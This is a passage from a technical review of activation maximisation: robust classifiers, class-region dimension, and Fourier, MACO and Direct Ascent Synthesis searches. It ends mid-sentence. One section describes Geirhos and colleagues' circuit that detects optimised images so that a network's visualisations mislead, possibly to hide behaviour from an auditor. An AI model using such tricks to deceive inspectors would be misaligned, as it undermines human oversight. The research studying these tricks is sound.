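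In this setting, adversarial training gives the weights that would be best if the variances were larger. If the variances rose to 1.5 and 0.5, the weights would be about 0.67 and 0.2, and gradient ascent would mainly change the shape. Accuracy would fall from over 99.9% to about 85%, because the classifier would make little use of the stripes. The original classifier had no error that better training could correct. Adversarial training makes its gradient more meaningful to people by discarding information they don't use.

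### Pictures from a single robust classifier

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether a robust classifier's gradient is good enough to make pictures without a generator or a penalty. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet and used its gradient to generate images.

1. Choose a class, shrink its real photographs to a quarter of their width and height, and fit a multivariate normal distribution to them.
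2. Draw a random image from this distribution and enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels. It has roughly the colours and layout of the class, but little detail.
3. Take 60 gradient steps of length 1 that raise log p(c|x), keeping the image within a distance of 40 from its starting point.

The researchers showed randomly selected results and described them as diverse and realistic. The classifier that produced them correctly labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs, fewer than AlexNet, yet unconstrained search on AlexNet produces fooling images. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't explain why a classifier's gradient produces recognisable pictures.

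The images had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. (Real photographs scored 331.9, far more than Barratt and Sharma measured, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.) BigGAN's FID was much better, at 7.4 against 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues plausibly explain the disagreement by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can also make the Inception Score's network confident. FID is the better guide here, and by that measure the robust classifier's images are much worse than those of a generator trained to imitate photographs.

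The starting images also supplied information beyond what the classifier provided, because they came from statistics of real photographs of the class. And robustness does not guarantee that a classifier has learned what an object looks like, because the classifier still needs only the features that separate the classes on its list. When the researchers trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras into horses, one version failed, seemingly because it associated "horse" with blue sky.

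The strength of the adversarial training also matters. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) edited photographs with a classifier trained at ε = 0.05, a sixtieth of the value that Santurkar and colleagues used. The classifier was nearly as accurate on photographs as a standard one and had more structured gradients. They report that a strongly robust classifier tends to lose fine edges and details. But their method also needed total variation, an L2 penalty, matched feature statistics and a discriminator that compares small patches with those of the original photograph. Slight robustness supplemented these constraints but did not replace them, much as robust guidance modestly improved diffusion models.

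### A classifier that is also a model of images

One can also train the classifier itself to represent p(x). Because the softmax uses only the differences between logits, ordinary training leaves their overall level free. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use that level to represent how probable the image is:

p(x, c) = exp(z_c) / Z, and therefore p(x) = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Z

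where Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. If one image's logits are all 10 higher than another's, the model treats it as e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable.

Training maximises log p(c|x) + log p(x). *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023), which applies the same idea to particle collisions, describes the procedure. The first term uses the ordinary classification loss. The second uses contrastive divergence, because computing Z would require summing Σ_j exp(z_j) over every possible image. Contrastive divergence raises Σ_j exp(z_j) on real images and lowers it on images the model generates. This resembles retraining on fooling images, except that the model generates new ones throughout training.

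The logit of such a model has an exact meaning. Since log p(x, c) = z_c − log Z,

∇z_c = ∇log p(c|x) + ∇log p(x)

If a classifier's training ties the level of its logits to p(x), maximising a class's logit gives equal weight to both terms of Bayes' rule, p(y|x) and p(x). Simonyan and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, whose training does not do this, so their search did not get this weighting from the logit.

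Grathwohl and colleagues report that the joint training improves robustness and the detection of unfamiliar images, and that the model's samples rival those of recent GANs. Because changing the classifier in this way also adds an image prior, the approach shares the weaknesses of learned priors. Hein and colleagues decided against a generative model because others had found that such models can assign high densities to images quite unlike their training data.

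### How much of the space a class region fills

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the class regions directly, using the searches from random noise described earlier. They stopped each search as soon as the confidence passed 90%, and collected up to a million samples per region. They used two methods to estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

The participation ratio (PR) depends on how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ_1, …, λ_D are the variances along the principal directions, then

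PR = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

When all D variances are equal, the ratio is D. With variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) divides each sample's distance to its second nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so for large regions the method gives only a lower bound.

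| Images | Values per image | PR | 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Class region of a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
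| Photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Images that CLIP matches to a caption | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly and none of them under attack. For CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes, the researchers required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and caption. Photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25. The region for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as those for meaningful captions, so the caption's meaning did not narrow the region.

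Strictly speaking, every class region has the full number of dimensions, including those of robust networks. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an image inside a region can change very slightly in any direction and remain inside. The two estimates describe how the samples spread out, which depends on the search. Each sample starts as noise that varies equally in all directions. If a short move is enough to reach 90% confidence, the sample still consists mostly of its starting noise, and the PR will be close to the maximum. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that the region comes close to almost any noise image, but weaker evidence about the region as a whole.

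### Robustness and dimension in 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The higher a network's accuracy under attack, the lower the dimension of its class regions. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

Only regions near the low end of the PR range produced recognisable samples. A network with 43% accuracy under attack had PRs between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable. In samples from a network with 60% accuracy, the researchers could recognise a dog (PR 307) and a horse (PR 289). In those from a network with 71% accuracy, they could recognise a horse (PR 140), a dog (PR 133) and a deer (PR 80). Even the deer region had about eight times the dimension of real photographs, and most samples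 from other classes still looked like noise. On ImageNet, samples from the lowest-dimensional regions showed distinct textures and parts of objects.

Salvatore and colleagues also make a causal claim, that the high dimension of class regions is the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. A region that fills almost all of the space comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. They support this with a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

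(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Real networks followed the same pattern. The search moved noise by a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero to reach the highest-dimensional ones. Searches starting from photographs gave similar results.

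The correlation is clear, but the cause could run the other way. Adversarial training, the main way to make networks robust, directly moves the boundaries of class regions away from photographs of other classes. The search then has to travel further, which replaces more of the starting noise and lowers the measured dimension. Low dimension would then be a by-product of robustness, and the trends in dimension and distance would be largely the same observation. The researchers see the trend as a successful prediction because nobody had trained these networks to reduce their dimension, but for the same reason, no experiment changed the dimension on its own.

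Low dimension alone would not make pictures recognisable. A region that contained one fixed pattern of static at every level of contrast would vary in only one direction, and people would recognise nothing in it. The region also has to vary in the ways that photographs do. The robust networks had made little progress on this, because the main directions of variation in their samples overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict. Testing the causal claim would require shrinking the class regions by some means other than adversarial training, then checking whether attacks become harder and whether the samples begin to look like their class.

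## The view that the search must be changed

A standard classifier's class region for "lion" seems to consist almost entirely of noise, but it also contains every photograph of a lion that the classifier labels "lion" with high confidence. On a third view, the classifier may therefore be good enough as it is, and a search through the pixels ends in noise because noise is easier to reach. A search that took different steps could reach a picture of a lion in the same region, without retraining the classifier or training a model of natural images.

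Fort and Whitaker (2025) make the boldest version of this claim in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They write that every discriminative model, meaning one that maps images to labels or descriptions, "contains within it the seeds of a generative model". They argue that noise and recognisable pictures can both produce the target output, and that the usual optimisation finds noise because it does not account for the structure of natural images.

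### Coarse and fine detail in natural images

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave's frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, f goes up to 112, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Each wave also has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets the position of its stripes. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into magnitudes and phases, and its inverse converts them back.

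In natural images, the power of a wave (its squared magnitude) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. Fort and Whitaker cite a 1994 paper by Ruderman for this. A wave with 2 cycles has about 2,500 times the power of one with 100. In static made of independent random pixels, all frequencies have the same power on average.

An image has four times as many waves with frequencies between 2f and 4f as between f and 2f. In natural images, which follow the 1/f² law, each of these finer waves has a quarter of the power, so every doubling of the frequency adds the same total power. There are almost seven doublings from 1 to 112 cycles, and the finest, from 56 to 112, holds about 15% of the power, compared with 75% in static, where all waves have the same power on average.

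Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, compared the average spectrum of ImageNet photographs with that of images optimised for a vision transformer, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. The optimised images had much more energy at high frequencies, even though the optimisation method was designed to limit those frequencies. They did not see this excess with older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

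### Where the fine grain comes from

Part of the explanation is how networks shrink an image as they process it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues point to strided convolutions and pooling, which both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel in a row falls under two filter positions and the rest under only one. The first group can therefore get larger gradients regardless of what the picture shows.

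Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. Backpropagation then sends the whole gradient to the position of that value and nothing to its neighbours, which leaves isolated spikes. Average-pooling shares the gradient equally across the block. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, found that the gradients had much less power at high frequencies, and concluded that max-pooling is a primary source of the problem. Max-pooling can't be the only source, because pixel searches on vision transformers, which don't use it, still produce noise, although cutting the image into patches resembles a convolution with a very large stride.

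Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give a more general reason. They use "frequency" to mean how rapidly log p(c|x) rises and falls as the value of a single pixel changes, not how closely stripes are spaced across an image. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so a ripple that is ten times narrower but just as high contributes ten times as much to the gradient. Small, rapid ripples in the classifier's output can therefore dominate the gradient while barely affecting the confidence.

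Another of their theorems shows that the remedy, averaging the gradient over random changes to the image, damps the rapid ripples. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average multiplies the gradient of a ripple with frequency ω by exp(−2π²σ²ω²). If σ is 0.2 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ripple that repeats once over the full range keeps about 45% of its gradient, and one that repeats ten times keeps almost none.

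The fine patterns may still be meaningful. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* notes that networks can use fine patterns to classify new photographs correctly, even when people can't recognise anything in the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports this. On their account, a search that avoids fine patterns also hides something the classifier uses.

### Shifting and scaling the image at every step

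A simple change to the search is to alter the image slightly before computing each gradient, as Olah and colleagues did.

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

If the gradient contains a fixed pattern of stripes one pixel wide, moving the image by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes, so the next step undoes the last. Averaged over all shifts of up to 16 pixels in either direction, such stripes keep about 3% of their strength, while a wave with one cycle across the whole image keeps about 96%. Shifting only cancels patterns tied to particular positions, like the checkerboard from strides. It does little against the many textures that convolutional networks respond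 to wherever they appear.

The method is still in use. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used random rotation, scaling and cropping to visualise directions inside a ResNet50, because optimising without them often produced high-frequency artefacts. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) used random changes in geometry and colour, as well as noise, when searching for images that match a caption, because an altered picture of a bird should still count as a bird. It calls these changes image priors.

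Strictly speaking, these alterations change what the search maximises as well as how it moves. The objective becomes

maximise the average over random alterations τ of log p(c|τ(x))

which is close to using a different classifier, one that looks at many altered copies of the image and combines its answers. That is a cheap version of the remedy in the previous section, applied without retraining.

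### Writing the image as a sum of waves

The Fourier parametrisation leaves the objective alone. Instead of the pixels, Olah and colleagues optimised the numbers that describe the waves, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. (They also removed the typical correlations between red, green and blue.) If x_f is the strength of a wave and z_f is the number that the search adjusts, the rescaling is roughly

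x_f = z_f / f

Let g_f be the gradient with respect to x_f. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z_f is g_f / f, so a step of size η changes z_f by η g_f / f and x_f by η g_f / f². For the same g_f, a wave with 2 cycles changes 2,500 times as much as one with 100 cycles. Olah and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. All the z_f then change at similar rates, and the coarse wave changes about 50 times as much as the fine one. This matches the 1/f² law for power, since power is proportional to amplitude squared.

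The new coordinates leave every image available to the search, with the same confidence as before. Olah and colleagues explain that they don't move the optima but can change which one the search reaches. The researchers were unsure how much of the improvement came from reaching a different optimum and how much from faster progress, because their searches kept improving for as long as they ran. Even with every other constraint switched off, the new coordinates seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

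This method has a close connection to the penalties discussed earlier. The squared distance that the search travels from z = 0 is

Σ z_f² = Σ f² x_f²

Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is −log p(x) for an image prior in which each wave follows a normal distribution with variance proportional to 1/f². A search that starts at flat grey and takes a limited number of steps stays fairly close to grey, so it behaves much like one with an L2 penalty that has the 1/f² law built in. The two differ if the search runs for long enough, because a penalty continues to limit the image's distance from grey, unlike a choice of coordinates.

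Reports differ on how well the method works with newer networks. Fel and colleagues write that deeper networks need more and larger random alterations, and that no number of alterations is enough for modern designs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* shows Fourier images for MobileNet, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, made in 1,000 steps. The images from all four networks have red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The MobileNet images repeat the insect many times, and the transformer's lack clear outlines. The paper offers only the pictures as evidence, and AlexNet's fooling images also had distinguishing parts like these spots and wings.

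### MACO

Fel and colleagues went a step further and took the magnitudes out of the search altogether. Their method, MACO, writes the spectrum as r e^(iφ), where r contains the magnitudes and φ the phases. It sets r to the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs and optimises only φ:

maximise over φ the average over τ of z_c(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and z_c is the logit of the class. Fine waves cannot take up more of the image than they do in an average photograph, however long the search runs. MACO optimises the phases because experiments found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The phases determine whether the fine waves line up into an edge or scatter into grain, and in MACO this depends on the network.

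MACO uses two random alterations instead of ten or more. It adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each value and crops out part of the image, on average 25% of it. The search takes 256 steps.

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues showed 500 images to six other classifiers. For images made with a ResNetV2, these classifiers chose the intended class for 82% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's. MACO also did better with two transformers, though FID improved by only 2% to 8%. (Görgün and colleagues, who tested MACO on other networks, found that CLIP recognised at most 17.5% of its images.)

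In a separate test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and had to choose the copy that would produce the stronger response in the network. Compared with people who saw no optimised images, those who saw MACO's had 2 to 2.5 times the odds of choosing correctly. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage. The test measures whether the images help people predict the network's response, which people can do without recognising a complete object.

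Fel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Logit of the class |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without either | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with random alterations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without them | 312.5 | 12.4 |

A natural spectrum is not enough to make an image natural. Fixing the magnitudes gave a better FID than the Fourier method only when combined with random alterations, and the crops made the largest difference.

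The least natural images had logits more than twice as high as the most natural ones, which counts against the view that only the search is at fault. Static scores higher on the measure that the search is supposed to maximise, and the methods that avoid static do so by producing images that score lower. Fel and colleagues similarly conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the logit. They also warn that an informative visualisation may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, since a network can respond to things that photographs rarely contain.

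### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker's method builds the image from layers of different sizes:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) )

Each layer P_r is a colour image of r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The method enlarges every layer to 224 × 224, adds them up and uses tanh to map the sum to valid pixel values. The 1 × 1 layer sets the overall colour, a 7 × 7 layer can place a dark hill under a bright sky, and the 224 × 224 layer can add grain. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

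The target is a caption instead of a class. CLIP turns the caption and the image each into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and the search maximises the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The search starts from an initial set of layers and runs for 100 steps.

1. Build the image at 336 × 336 pixels, larger than needed, so that there is room to shift it.
2. Make 32 copies, shift each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, crop it to 224 × 224 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
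3. Compute the similarity between each copy and the caption with three CLIP models, trained on different datasets.
4. Average the gradients and change every layer in that direction, with a learning rate of 0.2.

The search takes seconds on one graphics processor. At the end, the method crops the image to its central 224 × 224 pixels.

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why this prevents noise, but the formula suggests part of the reason. One number in the 7 × 7 layer covers about 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. If brightening any of those pixels would help, the sum is about 1,024 times as large as one pixel's gradient, and the whole patch brightens quickly. If the gradient alternates in sign between neighbouring pixels, as it does for fine grain, the contributions largely cancel, and only the finest layers can respond. Coarse patterns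 therefore get much larger steps, as in the Fourier parametrisation. The formula hardly restricts which images are possible, since the 224 × 224 layer alone could produce almost any image, including static.

The main evidence for the layers is a comparison of three pictures. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random alterations and several CLIP models produced some structure, but not a coherent picture. Adding the layers as well produced a coherent, natural-looking picture. According to Fort and Whitaker, the layers also fail without the shifts and noise, while the second and third CLIP models improve the result only marginally.

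Other examples include volcanic eruptions, a winter night in Cambridge and recognisable national flags. The method can also start from a photograph's embedding and recover much of the photograph's layout and style, although the embedding reduces its 150,528 numbers to 512. These results all come from CLIP, which learned from captions that may describe an entire scene, so they are weaker evidence about a classifier that only has to tell 1,000 labels apart.

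### How well the claim holds up

The layers encode an assumption about natural images, that large areas tend to change together. Fort and Whitaker call them a "multi-resolution prior". No network was trained to learn this assumption, but it is still information about which images occur, and it did not come from the classifier's output. MACO takes such information directly from photographs, as one average magnitude per wave. Fort and Whitaker's result shows that a very simple prior can be enough when it acts through the steps of the search, but it does not show that a prior is unnecessary.

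The published pictures also depended on additional prompts. For most of them, the search maximised

similarity to the caption − 0.3 × similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" − 0.3 × similarity to "multiple exposure"

and added a weighted prompt about high-quality rendering. The first correction keeps CLIP from writing the caption into the picture. Lettering can be large and smooth, so a preference for coarse patterns doesn't remove it, and an image of the words "volcanic eruption" may match the caption well. The second correction discourages images stacked on top of one another. For flags, the researchers added a prompt for a "cohesive single subject". People who had seen the failures chose these prompts, and they made up for weaknesses in CLIP's score that the new search had left in place.

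Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were "particularly bad at being turned into generators", for no obvious reason. Some property of the model that nobody has identified evidently matters too, because if the search were the whole problem, the same improved search should work about equally well on similar models.

The paper gives little quantitative evidence beyond the power spectrum of a generated image, which falls roughly as 1/f². This is a weak test of naturalness, because MACO's images have a natural spectrum by construction and can still be poor. The paper reports no FID scores and no study with human judges.

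D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) provide an outside measurement in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, though they developed a rival method. They used 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with random alterations | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 |
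| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.4 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues' method | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| Search on an adversarially trained CLIP | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Latent diffusion model | 23.3 | 20.0 |

With one CLIP model, the layered search had a worse FID than the pixel search, and with three it was only moderately better. FID may be somewhat unfair here, because it also penalises a recognisable picture that looks like a painting. But the same table shows a far larger gain from adversarial training, which changes the model instead of the search. The pixel search also had by far the highest CLIP similarity to the captions, 61.4 against 36.9 for the layered search with three models, so a high score was again weak evidence of image quality.

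D'Orazio and colleagues' own method is partly a change of search. It represents the image as a small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour, much like the networks behind the evolved patterns of 2014, and adjusts the parts that control coarse detail before those that control fine detail. It also draws on real photographs, starting the search from a blurred image whose caption resembles the prompt and adding a term that keeps the result close to the CLIP embeddings of similar photographs. Its better FID is therefore not evidence that changing the search alone is enough.

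### Why random samples still look like noise

Salvatore and colleagues found that samples from the class regions of standard networks look like noise. But those regions can still contain recognisable images. The searches that produced the samples started from static and stopped before moving far from it. Even perfectly random samples would probably look like noise, because photographs vary in so few directions that they make up a vanishingly small part of the region.

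The network also affects how many photographs the region contains. Standard networks often classify CIFAR-10 test images with at least 95% confidence, so a threshold of 90% puts those images inside the region. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in the test images they classify correctly, so many ordinary photographs fall outside it.

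## How much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the constraint

In all three views, a naturalness constraint can turn static into something that looks like a lion, but the views differ on the source of the lion's appearance. If the problem is a missing image prior, the constraint supplies information about photographs that the classifier's output does not contain. If the problem is the search, the classifier already has that information and the constraint only helps the search reach it. Ilyas and colleagues, who would retrain the classifier, argue that constraints hide patterns that the classifier uses.

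How much of the picture comes from the classifier matters for feature visualisation, because a detail that comes from the constraint is not evidence about the classifier. It need not matter to someone who only wants a picture of a lion.

### Details that the classifier does not determine

The argument for a strong constraint is that people learn very little about a network from static, except that static can fool it. Constrained images have at least given researchers something to check. For example, one captioning network's images for "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained no birds.

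The drawback of a naturalness constraint is that the finished picture does not show which of its details matter to the classifier. Suppose that a classifier's confidence in "lion" depends on the mane but not on the grass under the lion's feet. Changing the grass leaves log p(c|x) unchanged, so ∇log p(c|x) has no effect on the grass, and ∇log p(x) alone determines what it looks like. The mane and the grass still look equally sharp in the finished picture. The constraint can also rule out a faint pattern that strongly raises the confidence, so that the picture omits a detail that matters to the classifier.

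One can work out what a simple penalty adds to the picture. Total variation favours flat patches, and nothing in its formula could produce an ear or a wheel, whereas a generator trained on photographs can produce both. According to Görgün and colleagues, a key drawback of generators and similar learned priors is that it is unclear which parts of the picture reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator.

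Their own method, VITAL, has a similar problem. It uses no generator, but it matches the picture to 50 real photographs of the class, and its loss contains no logit. This matching can put dry grass in the picture whether or not the "lion" logit depends on it. A feature that none of the matched layers represents cannot influence the loss, so the network still limits the result. But the picture shows what the network represents in photographs of lions, which may be much more than it uses to classify them.

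Relevance weighting is meant to limit the picture to what the network uses to recognise the class. It removed most of the stem from the "agaric" picture, which suggests that the stem came from the photographs and had little to do with how the network recognises an agaric. That conclusion and the weighted picture itself are reliable only if the relevance scores are right.

### Circuits that change the picture but not the behaviour

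In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how far a visualisation can depart from what a network does with photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant test images. To show that this can happen, they built a small circuit into Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet).

1. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts.
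2. Add a small classifier E that looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimisation.
3. Compute B = max(0, D − kE), where k is larger than any activation of D or F.
4. Compute C = max(0, F + kE − k).
5. Output A = B + C.

For example, let k be 100. A photograph of a feather might give F = 12, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B is 0, C is 12, and A responds exactly as F does. During optimisation E is 0, so B equals D and C is 0. The gradient of A therefore passes only through D, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Anyone who visualised A would conclude that it detects doughnuts, although on photographs it responds only to feathers.

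The circuit needs E to distinguish photographs from images produced by optimisation accurately. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimisation, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. The task is easy because optimisation starts from noise and its images never come to resemble photographs.

The researchers repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each class got the visualisation of the class 100 places further along the list. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace D with a filter that stored a picture of their choice. When they chose the Mona Lisa, the search produced a distorted version of it.

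A second trick works without a detector. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range for photographs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. The altered network also made the same predictions as the original on 5,878 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

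Both tricks also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the detector reached 99.19% accuracy without retraining. Some photographs activated the robust network's silent units slightly more than the optimised images did, so the units needed a lower threshold, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%. Adversarial training therefore reduced the difference between optimised images and photographs but did not eliminate it.

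An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a circuit, and building one requires access to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues present the circuit mainly as a proof of concept, though they also mention that a company might want to use one to hide something from an auditor. The circuit shows that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine its visualisations.

Both tricks depend on optimised images differing from photographs. A constraint strong enough to make optimised images indistinguishable from photographs would defeat the detector, but it would also supply most of the picture, making it harder to tell which details come from the network. Using real photographs instead is not safe either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others showing that a network can also be manipulated so that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly are misleading.

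### Whether the layers process the picture like a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in a normal Inception-V1. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in the middle layers as well as at the output.

They chose ten classes at random and used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten images for each. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then rescaled the results so that two photographs from the same class typically score 1 and two from different classes typically score 0.

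The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that their activations resembled those of photographs of the intended class no more than the activations of photographs of unrelated classes do. The similarity rose only in the last third. The low scores matter because they extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Differences only in early layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat in unusual colours. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

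The optimised images' low scores do not seem to be due only to their unfamiliarity. In all but the last few layers, two photographs from the same class outside ImageNet still resembled each other much more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs.

The comparison may still overstate the difference, because it depends on where features appear in the image as well as which features appear. The largest layer compared has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, and the correlation pairs the values position by position. Photographs of a class often share a layout, with the object near the middle. Optimised images tend to repeat a motif across the whole frame, so they could activate the same channels as the photographs but at different positions, and score low. VITAL ignores positions when it sorts activations, so an image could match the photographs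 perfectly by VITAL's measure and still score low on this test.

The check can also be too lenient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cow. Constraints that draw on real photographs are the most likely to produce such a picture, so passing the check is weak evidence when they are used.

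### What a maximum reveals about a function

An improved method of activation maximisation might pass the check, but it could not come with a general guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues prove this by treating a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualisation, which gives the images with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations. They then ask how well someone could predict f(x) for a new image x from this information.

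Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error without strong assumptions about f.

The proof builds two functions with the same visualisation. Suppose the input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and both functions have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A sufficiently large neural network can represent either function exactly, so knowing that f is a neural network does not help.

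The table shows what an ideal visualisation guarantees under different assumptions.

| What one knows about f | Can one predict f(x) to any chosen accuracy? | Can one tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average loss | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
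| It cannot change faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The best image for a weighted sum shows whether each weight is positive or negative, but not how large it is. For example, take an image of two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and compare f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ with g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both are highest when the two pixels are white and lowest when they are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. For an image with 150,528 values, the visualisation would not show which of them matter.

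The row about the rate of change gives some support to the view that the classifier must be changed, because the outputs of robust networks tend to change more slowly. But how slowly they need to change depends on the function, and the fooling methods still worked on a robust network.

The theorem concerns the worst case and covers only methods based on maximisation. Visualisations may still be informative for the networks that people actually train, but the theorem rules out knowing this in advance without further assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with a known structure or departing radically from maximising activations. VITAL does the latter, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but this does not give VITAL a guarantee of its own.

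### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

Nothing guarantees that a visualisation reflects the classifier rather than the constraint, but researchers can test whether people predict a unit's behaviour better after seeing its visualisations. The natural comparison is with photographs that strongly activate the same unit, which require no optimisation.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues made this comparison for channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial of their first experiment, a participant saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The references were either photographs or images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the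 channel.

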